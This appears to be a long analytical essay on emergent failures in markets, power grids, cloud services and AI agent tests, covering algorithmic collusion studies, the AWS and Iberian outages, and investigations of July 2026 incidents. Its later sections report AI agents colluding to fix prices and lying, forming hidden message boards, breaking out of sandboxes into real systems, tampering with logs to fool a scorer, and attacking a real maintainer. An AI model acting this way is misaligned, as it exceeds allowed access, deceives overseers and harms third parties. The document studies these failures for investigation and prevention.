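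Brown (2025), in the *Bloomberg* opinion piece *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. The harm to liquidity is the same under any name, but Brown's point does affect who deserves blame. It applies well to the overcautious programs, which have each merely misjudged their options, but less well to the price-trigger programs, which have each learned to punish the others for competing.

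### Speculators that plan ahead

These programs only react to what has worked before. Dou, Goldstein and Ji later studied speculators that also plan, meaning they estimate how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) covered the work for a wider audience in October.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with trend-followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct mispricing. When good news arrives, informed speculators buy aggressively at the same time. The trend-followers then buy too, pushing the price above the asset's true value. The speculators all sell to the trend-followers, in what Goldstein calls a crash-like reversal. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

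This should be hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to abandon the plan, and if one fails to do its part and no bubble forms, the others have little way to punish it. The programs overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating.

The planners resemble Hall's imagined Flo, except that several of them act together. Both the change in the AI and the state of the market made a difference, since the programs that only react did not produce this pattern, and the planners settled on these destabilising strategies only when trend-following was strong. Investigators of the resulting crash would see that well-informed traders had bought on good news and sold near the top, but honest traders with good judgement would leave much the same record.

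### Language models and the rules of the market

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning programs, probably because they were trained on so much writing about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models set prices in a simulated market much like Calvano's. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. A firm could therefore raise prices unintentionally by including a harmless-looking phrase in its instructions, even if its model had learned no unusual aim.

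Explicitly warning AI agents not to collude may not stop them. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that language-model sellers could drift into keeping prices high even without a channel for coordinating. Telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion often failed when collusion remained profitable and nothing in the simulation enforced the warning.

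Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a warning with actual enforcement. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price follows from the total. (The two speculators above face the same arithmetic.) Here two firms could make several products, so they could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in different goods. The researchers tested six pairings of language models, three of them with the same model on both sides, and ran 90 simulations under each of three sets of rules:

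- With no rules against collusion, half of the runs ended in severe collusion.
- A written ban in the models' instructions brought no reliable improvement.
- A public system of rules and penalties, which a separate program enforced using evidence from the market, cut severe collusion to 5.6% of runs.

The enforcement program changed what the firms could expect if they colluded but left their decisions to the same models, which then behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the market's rules were a cause, but weaker evidence that the models had begun to compete in earnest, because the penalties and the researchers' measure of collusion both relied on visible features of the market. Some models may have learned only to avoid the pattern that drew penalties.

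The failed ban complicates the structural explanation. A model told only to make a profit is doing what it was asked when it divides the market, but a model that colludes after being told not to is acting against its operator's stated wishes. Arguably, the operator gave it two conflicting goals and rewarded only one, but many employees face the same conflict, and we would still expect them to obey the ban.

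### The vending-machine cartels

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, makes the opposite comparison by keeping the market the same and changing the model. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there.

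Two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, did the same. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models also lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, gives a partial explanation, which is that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

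Changing the model made a large difference, which suggests that the simulated market's incentives were not the only cause. Andon Labs could not find any instance of Opus 4.8 engaging in the deception or pursuit of power it had seen in the earlier models. Knight Capital's servers provided a similar comparison.

Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices after Anthropic removed the training, though less often, and that it threatened other agents with a price war if they broke the agreement. Anderson's claim in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the lying, cartels and threats disappeared is therefore too strong for the cartels. The removed training seems to explain the dishonesty better than the price-fixing.

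Even that conclusion is less secure than the one about Knight's servers. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may differ in many other ways, and Anthropic does not report testing the same model with and without the training. Opus 4.6 had also formed a cartel, which Anthropic does not mention in its explanation. Rivals in the Arena are also part of the market, so a model tested against different rivals is not in quite the same market.

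A comparison between models within the same runs avoids some of these problems. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. All three faced the same customers and incentives, which counts against the idea that these incentives would lead any trader to collude. GPT-5.5 also finished ahead of Fable 5, though refusing to join a cartel can itself be profitable because an outsider can undercut the members' high prices.

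In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about one time in twenty. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination.

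The behaviour continued in later models, and not only in Anthropic's. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke truces and ignored refunds while setting a record for profit. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in the same test and soon sold below it. When models from competing developers all start coordinating in the same setting, the setting is probably part of the cause.

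The vending experiment shows that a different model can behave better in the same market, and the Cournot experiment shows that the same models can behave better under different rules. These findings are compatible because both the model and the market can be causes of the same cartel. Dou and colleagues likewise found that changing only the amount of noise made collusion appear or vanish, and so did changing how the programs learned.

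### Whose intention counts

Experiments of this kind can show what made collusion more likely, but not whether it was misalignment, because that depends on what someone wanted the agent to do. On one reading, a colluding agent has done its job, because its owner rewarded profit and it found the most profitable course. The fault then lies with a market that makes collusion profitable. On the other reading, the agent has learned to pursue profit by means that its owner would reject and the law forbids, and those means are unacceptable even if the owner didn't explicitly rule them out.

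The instructions in Vending-Bench support the first reading, because they tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. A profile of the company, *Andon Labs*, adds that the Arena instructions for Mythos Preview threatened the less successful agents with shutdown. A person who fixed prices under such orders would at least have an excuse. Andon Labs also notes that the models often realised they were in a simulation, where no real customers would overpay.

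Anthropic described the behaviour its training had encouraged as misaligned, and gave up some business performance to get rid of it. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but set about arranging it later in the same run. Ignorance of the law can't explain that, although the model might have given the rules more weight if real customers had been paying.

The verdict changes with the person whose wishes serve as the standard:

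| Conduct | Against the operator's wishes? | Against the developer's wishes? | Against the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculators in Dou and colleagues' study punish aggressive trading | No, it raises profit | The same people built and ran them | Hard to establish without communication or intent |
| Language models divide a Cournot market despite a written ban | Yes, by its stated wishes | Probably | Probably, if the firms were real |
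| Claude Opus 4.7 joins a vending cartel | No, the instructions asked only for money | Yes | Yes, if the firms were real |

If the developer's wishes count as well as the operator's, Opus 4.7 was misaligned even if its operator had no complaint. Hammond and colleagues judge by the operator's wishes, so they could reach the opposite conclusion about the same emails without either side being wrong about the facts. The developer's wishes are more useful for judging whether companies can reliably give their models the aims they intend, and the operator's are more relevant to whether a trading firm deserves a fine.

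The law is a poor guide to whether the fault lies in the AI or in the market. Goldstein explains that regulators have traditionally required evidence of explicit communication or intent before treating human traders as colluding, because people would struggle to collude without them. Learning programs can collude without either, so he thinks the rules may need to change. If they did, the speculators' conduct could become unlawful even though the programs and their aims had stayed the same.

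Competition could also make misalignment more common. Without the training that Anthropic had removed, Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices about twice as high. A firm that chose its agents by profit alone would have picked Opus 4.7, which would have given developers who wanted its business a reason to keep the training. This pressure doesn't always favor dishonest agents, since Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8 and still finished behind it in the Arena. But where dishonest agents do earn more, firms' buying choices could keep an unintended aim in the model even if no buyer asked for it.

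## Do power and cloud outages raise the same difficulty?

Trading firms compete, so they keep their programs' rules secret. The companies that run a power grid or cloud service have more reason to cooperate, because they all want the service to stay up. This should make failures easier to explain, and it does when one company owns everything that failed. When many companies each own a part, investigations can take almost as long as they did after the flash crash.

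### Amazon's missing addresses

Late on 19 October 2025, services began to fail in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The main disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of the same program that interfered with each other.

The program helps to manage the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates the name of an online service into the numerical addresses of the machines that provide it. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, has hundreds of thousands of these records. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that the others can carry on if one breaks. That night they interfered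 with each other as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main regional address with its own old one.
4. The second Enactor's routine clean-up deleted plans that were many generations old, including the one that had just come back into force.

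This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. Programmers call such a fault a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. Engineers identified the DNS records as the source within 50 minutes and had restored them all by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure began.

The outage continued because other automated systems had fallen behind. AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines, and a management program must hold a current "lease" on a machine before it can start a new virtual server there. Leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When the database came back, the program tried to renew so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

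Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the program can complete 100 renewals a second and an attempt expires after 60 seconds. If it works on 10,000 at once, they all take 100 seconds, so they all expire. If it accepts only 5,000, they all finish in 50 seconds. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, but its engineers eventually got renewals working again by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines running the program.

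A third problem then arose in the automatic health checks, which remove servers that don't respond. The checks were testing new servers before their network settings had arrived, so servers failed, passed and failed again. This overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered the automatic removal of working capacity. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic removal.

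AWS describes the original fault as a latent defect. It was also an emergent failure, because it took two Enactors to produce it. AWS owned both copies, so it could treat their interaction as a bug and fix the shared code. If two rival firms had each run one Enactor, they could have argued over whether the slow one or the one that deleted the plan was to blame. Whether people call something a bug or a structural failure may therefore depend partly on who owns the parts.

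AWS does not mention a learned system at any step, and it could read an Enactor's code instead of having to infer its objective. But outsiders have to take AWS's word for this, since customers could not check its account against the logs. The company did admit to an error of its own, which makes the account more credible.

### A blackout with many owners

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The outage affected more than 50 million people, some for up to 16 hours. Two weeks later, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. In October 2025 the panel published its account of the sequence of events, and on 20 March 2026 it published its final report, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

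This was the first blackout in Europe caused by excessively high voltage. Grid operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and electrical equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while transmission lines carrying little electricity tend to raise it.

Half an hour before the collapse, the grid had begun to oscillate. Spanish and French operators calmed it by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also pushed the voltage up, though it stayed within limits. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the rest of the sequence from the final report:

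- **From 12:32:00** voltage rose at many points. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and smaller wind and solar units cut another 208 MW or disconnected, for unknown reasons.
- **12:32:57** A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it.
- **12:33:16 to 12:33:18** Plants in Badajoz and several other provinces disconnected, removing more than 1,600 MW.
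- **12:33:19** Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid.
- **12:33:24** The last link to France shut down.

Under Spanish rules at the time, renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A solar farm that absorbed 20 units of reactive power at 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. So each cut in output raised the voltage further, and the higher voltage triggered protective equipment that disconnected more plants. This feedback loop was much like the one in a falling market, where loss limits play the role of the protective equipment. Spain and Portugal also had automatic systems that cut off customers in an emergency. These worked as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of generation, and cutting off customers does not lower a high voltage.

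ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for the press, identifies several interacting weaknesses rather than a single root cause. Some were in the rules. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but some plants only had to stay connected up to that level, which left no margin. Others were failures to follow the rules, such as plants whose protective equipment was set to disconnect them too early. Several conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

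Slow human action was another factor. Large coils called shunt reactors can absorb reactive power, but operators in Spain switched them by hand. The operators had disconnected some during the oscillations because the voltage was then too low. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and the operators didn't have time to connect the rest. None of the causes the panel identified involved a learned system.

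### What the missing records hid

The panel could simulate the grid much more reliably than investigators of the flash crash could simulate traders, because electricity obeys known physical laws. Its simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

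Collecting data was a bigger problem. The operators in Portugal and France promptly gave the panel what it needed, but data from Spain were harder to get, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). When the panel published its first report in October 2025, it still lacked information from several Spanish distributors and generating companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The panel later recommended a permanent data-sharing system so that legal negotiations would not delay the next investigation.

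Some of the records may never have existed. The panel could not find out why certain plants had disconnected before the blackout, because their owners all said they had no fault recordings. Other records were timestamped by clocks that were not synchronized closely enough to show the order of events. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes these admissions, and in it Paul McArdle wonders how complete the panel's diagram of causes can be.

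The gaps in the records probably don't undermine the main explanation, since the rise in voltage and the largest disconnections are well documented. They would matter far more in a search for a misaligned system. If an AI agent had controlled one of the smaller plants and disconnected it for a reason of its own, the evidence would have been in the kind of record that was missing.

Rooftop solar panels were even harder to investigate because neither the grid operators nor the local distributors could monitor most of them individually. The investigators had to rely on data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. The data showed that many panels had switched off as the voltage rose.

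### Who should have prevented it

The panel left liability to national authorities, and people in Spain have argued about it ever since. Marina Serrano, head of the association of large Spanish utilities, blames the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), she says the operator ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large spinning generators) and ignored earlier warnings about voltage.

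Synchronous generators supply inertia and can also control voltage. According to the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have saved the grid, but more voltage control could have. The complaint is therefore plausible only if it is about voltage control. Even then, extra generators might not have helped enough, because some of those already running had absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

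The but-for test doesn't clearly identify a single cause either. The missing reserve of reactive power could have come from conventional power stations, from renewable plants under different rules, or from reactors that switched on automatically. If each of these alone would have been enough, each party can truthfully say that another could have prevented the blackout.

Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, began formal proceedings in April 2026. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reported that the CNMC was investigating the grid operator and had opened 19 cases over power plants. A week later, the CNMC (2026) announced more cases, some about conduct on other days. It added that the blackout had many causes and that the alleged breaches did not in themselves show who had caused it. A fine in one of these cases would therefore be weak evidence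 about the cause, much like Sarao's admission in his civil case.

These cases are also slow. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to close about fifty of them in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, more than 19 months after the blackout, the regulator was still preparing to issue the first fines, which were for minor breaches.

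### Virginia's data centres leave together

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line against lightning failed in the eastern United States. Moments later, data centres in Northern Virginia that had been using about 1,500 MW stopped drawing power from the grid. The data centres had their own backup supply, so there was no blackout, but the grid suddenly had too much electricity and its frequency and voltage rose. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not for the loss of so many large customers at once.

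Two sensible automatic rules explain what happened. When a fault shuts down a power line, equipment usually reconnects it after a moment, since many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so reconnecting the line caused another brief drop in voltage. Data centres can get through such a drop on batteries, but many had protective controls that counted the drops and switched to backup power after the third. A presentation from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, calls this a "3 strikes you're out" approach (Bauer, 2025, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*).

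This was a correlated failure, because many data centres followed the same rule and detected the same three voltage drops. A planner testing one data centre might find nothing wrong, and its owner would agree, because the equipment had protected the computers as intended.

Separate ownership also hid the problem. A Power Magazine article on a later incident noted that effects on the grid do not show up as a problem in a data centre's own event log. The grid operator could see that the demand had vanished, but the reason was in the settings of its customers' equipment. Even so, NERC had publicly described the shared rule by March 2025, eight months after the event. So many sites had done the same thing that investigators didn't need a complete record from each.

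Correctly diagnosing the first loss did not prevent others. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, recorded a second loss of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025 and its largest so far, around 3,000 MW, on 22 July 2026. After the July loss, it brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, objected that the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" after an ordinary fault.

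Regulators first gave advice, then required action. In September 2025 NERC recommended better practices for connecting large customers. The replies showed that many companies lacked adequate procedures, and on 4 May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which set out essential actions on data centres and similar customers. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) reports that grid companies' planning studies had failed to predict a series of losses of demand from such customers since 2022. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that these events happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

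AI's role here was indirect. Demand for AI is one reason companies are building so many data centres, and having more of them means that more electricity demand can drop off the grid at once. But simple protective equipment triggered the disconnection, and it would have done so whatever the computers were being used for.

### Five outages in a week

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US air traffic system. The air traffic outage led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

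How suspicious such a cluster should seem depends on how common large outages are. If newsworthy outages happen independently at an average rate of one a week, the chance of at least five in a given week is about 0.4%, but the chance that some week in a year has that many is about 17%. If the average is one every two weeks, the yearly chance drops to about 0.9%. These figures therefore depend heavily on what people count as newsworthy, and people probably include smaller outages once the news is reporting a wave of them.

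AI can also lead to outages indirectly. AI models have become good at finding security flaws in software, and organisations are hurrying to fix them before attackers can use them. A rushed fix can break something. The US director of national intelligence gave this explanation for the NSA's outage.

In that case AI contributed to the outage without any AI system failing or pursuing a wrong aim. The model found real flaws, as its users wanted, and the harm came from how quickly people had to act on them. This is a structural cause in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad sense, because it works through pressure on organisations. The same pressure could make several organisations fail in the same week even if their networks were not connected. Investigators who look for a common attacker or a shared supplier could miss a shared rush to install fixes, so a finding of "no evidence of a link" may not rule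 out this cause.

There is still little evidence for this route. An official applied it to only one of the five outages, which does not show that it explains the other four. Checking would require knowing what each organisation changed just before its outage, and whether it would have made that change so quickly if AI had not found the flaw. Each organisation can answer for itself, so Microsoft's denial is mainly evidence about its own case. The records needed to check all five are spread among three companies, an intelligence agency and an aviation authority.

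### One owner or many

The four cases differ in how long an explanation took and in who held the evidence:

| Event | Automation involved | Did a learned system take part? | Who held the records | Time to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Programs that manage internet addresses, leases and health checks | None reported | One company | 50 minutes to locate the first fault |
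| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Protective equipment at power plants, emergency disconnection of customers | None reported | Grid operators, distributors, plant owners and inverter makers | 5 months for the sequence, nearly 11 for the causes |
| Virginia, July 2024 | Reconnection of a power line, protective equipment at data centres | None reported | Grid companies and data centre owners | 8 months or less |
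| US outages, November 2026 | Different in each case | Microsoft denied it for its own outage | Each organisation separately | An official explanation for the NSA within weeks |

Diagnosis was quickest where one owner held both the code and the logs, and slowest where the records were split among many owners. Knight Capital also fits this pattern, since its staff saw at once that the problem was at their own firm.

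The times are not strictly comparable. AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to find which part had failed, but they still had to work out why. The European panel's 11 months include writing 472 pages and agreeing on recommendations. The AWS fault was also simpler, since it began with one empty record. A company with a complex fault and poor logs could take much longer. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of complexity.

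A complete record of events is not always enough, and access to the systems' rules seems to matter at least as much. Researchers had every E-mini trade from the day of the flash crash but not the trading programs' rules, whereas AWS had both its logs and its code. In Virginia, investigators could identify the rule because so many data centres used it.

Single ownership also makes it easier to act on a diagnosis. AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. PJM cannot change the settings in its customers' buildings, and it saw the same failure recur two years later at twice the size.

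### If AI agents ran more of it

These cases show little sign that AI agents run power grids or the core of cloud services. Grid operators have long used machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, but these forecasts don't operate equipment. In Spain, people switched the reactors, and equipment with fixed settings disconnected the plants. At AWS, engineers carried out the repairs that finally worked. Cloud companies can give tasks to AI agents without announcing it, so outsiders know less about how widely agents are used there than in power grids.

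More automation would sometimes help. The European panel recommended that reactors switch on automatically, because people had been too slow. A simple controller with a rule that anyone can read can do this, so a grid operator can gain speed without the uncertainty of a learned system.

It would be riskier for many owners to install agents that each optimise their own part. Chiodo and Müller imagine electricity companies that control their customers' car chargers and appliances. Each company calculates that 2 a.m. is the best time to switch them on because demand is low, so a huge load arrives all at once. British grid operators already deal with a similar surge when a popular television programme ends and people put their kettles on. They can check the television schedule in advance, but they would have no schedule of what a dozen competing agents planned to do.

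The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of systems. With N systems there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 systems form 1,225 pairs and 100 form 4,950. The two systems in most pairs will never affect each other, but doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the work of testing every pair.

Darius and colleagues explore a future electricity grid in which AI agents trade energy at several levels. In their scenarios, the agents might herd, keep prices high without an agreement, or develop ways of communicating that nobody designed. No grid has yet shown these behaviors, but the scenarios suggest that the problems found in experiments with AI traders could reach the power supply through the electricity market, even if AI does not control the grid's switches.

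Learned systems would also make a failure harder to diagnose. A protective relay disconnects a solar farm when the voltage passes a set number, which an investigator can look up. If an AI agent ran the farm and earned money for helping to steady the voltage, it might learn to profit from instability, like Hall's Flo, and start to disconnect the farm a little early on days when the voltage is rising. On the grid's instruments, this would look the same as a relay with a cautious setting, and Spain had many of those. To tell the two apart, investigators would need a record of why the agent disconnected the farm, but some Spanish plant owners could not provide such a record even for a relay.

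## What is learned when AI agents' reasoning is recorded and the event is replayed?

AI agents can leave a better record than a protective relay or a trading program of 2010. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can store that text along with every action. If the model still exists, investigators can also run it again with something changed. Two incidents in July 2026 gave investigators much of this evidence. Both happened during tests of hacking ability and did not involve markets or power grids, but investigators again had to work out how much to blame the agents themselves and how much to blame their surroundings and their effects on each other.

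### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Many agents instead found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service. Some reached the internet, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

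OpenAI gave three outside researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research six days on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' full reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

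The recorded reasoning showed that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs would probably have suspected ordinary data theft. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not produce the answer. They had found answers another way, but a published paper about the test led them to believe that the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

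The agents were misaligned by the standards of OpenAI, their developer and operator. Their instructions allowed only the intended method, and agents that joined the attack recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. The setting also contributed, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with broken tasks, and connected them to a service where they could notice one another.

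Stopping any one of the message board's founders would probably have changed little, just as removing one of the 100 equal sellers would not have prevented the crash. Agents had first left each other notes in May, and they had started another board about five hours before the main one. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, it wiped an earlier board, and agents had a new one within about two days.

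### Did the group make its members worse?

Some agents gave their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson quotes one that noted "peers doing it", and thinks the public evidence suggests that the group made its members' failures worse. But he points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The group may only have brought together agents that were misbehaving anyway.

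There is good evidence for this kind of selection. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Selection could also produce a group of this size, since the 700 attackers would be only 3.5% of the agents if 20,000 were running.

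Some of the tendency to cheat existed before July. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. It believes this began when models that had learned to work with other agents through an approved tool started doing so without the tool. But the research model also trained while an earlier message board existed, so previous groups may have helped form the habit.

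The timing of the attack suggests that the group had an influence as well. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that a break-in would work. Selection can explain why the board was full of cheats, but not why hundreds of them switched to the same target within hours. Still, agents that were already willing to break in would also have switched once they learned of a working method, so the message may have given them the means without making them more willing.

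A few transcripts show something closer to a change of mind. One agent wrote that it should not harm a real system and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information, which makes little sense for an agent that cares only about its own score. However, the agents that recruited them looked for agents that had little computing budget left or whose scores already seemed lost, so those that agreed often gave up little.

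Other agents found the board but refused to join the attack. OpenAI quotes some that judged the attack unethical and left, and reports that a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Anderson, writing on the day OpenAI published this, knew of no agent that had tried to stop the group.

The investigation had no comparison group, because it covered only agents that had used the board. About 58% of them joined the attack. That figure would be weak evidence of the group's influence if half of similar agents without a board also attacked outside systems, and strong evidence if only one in a hundred did. The best test would be to hide the board from a random half of the agents that were about to find it. Nobody could run this test on the main model because, after the incident, OpenAI had taken the reasonable precaution of deactivating and encrypting it and closing it even to its own researchers.

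Most likely, agents that were already cheating found the board, and the board led them into a more serious attack than most would have attempted alone. The evidence that they were already cheating is much stronger than the evidence that the board made the attack more serious.

The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards against hacking, was not monitoring the agents' reasoning, and let some agents work for far longer than its public products allow. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products made models less likely to compromise outside systems, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. Those experiments presumably used other models, since the main one was locked away. They suggest that conditions mattered a great deal, although running 100 times as many agents would cancel out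 a 100-fold reduction in the risk from each.

### A record too long to read

The investigators of the Iberian blackout had too few records, whereas Wijk and colleagues had many transcripts that were millions of words or word fragments long. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. The agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent's action had been plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

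In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also deliberately made the log show a different action from the one they carried out, whereas a faulty relay may at most leave no record. All the cases the investigators found occurred in small, obvious tests, and the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. But skilful tampering would be designed to avoid detection, so the investigators may have missed some.

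The investigators could not explain why a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They thought that some outside process had probably shut the agents down, but they did not know which one.

A search of the records can miss incidents even when nobody has altered them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given it access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It missed the fourth because it had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts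 and found no other case as serious.

### Running Mythos 5 again

The other July incident is more useful for studying causes because investigators could still run the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

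Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were characters in the exercise. If that false belief caused the attack, the failure might be mainly a factual mistake, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a joke told to someone at a funeral. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did at AISI, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using counterfactual replays, which run an event again with one element changed.

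During long tasks, Mythos 5 continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, then let it continue for up to 50 steps while another program simulated the websites it visited. In separate runs, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. After about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, far below the 100% observed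 without that section.

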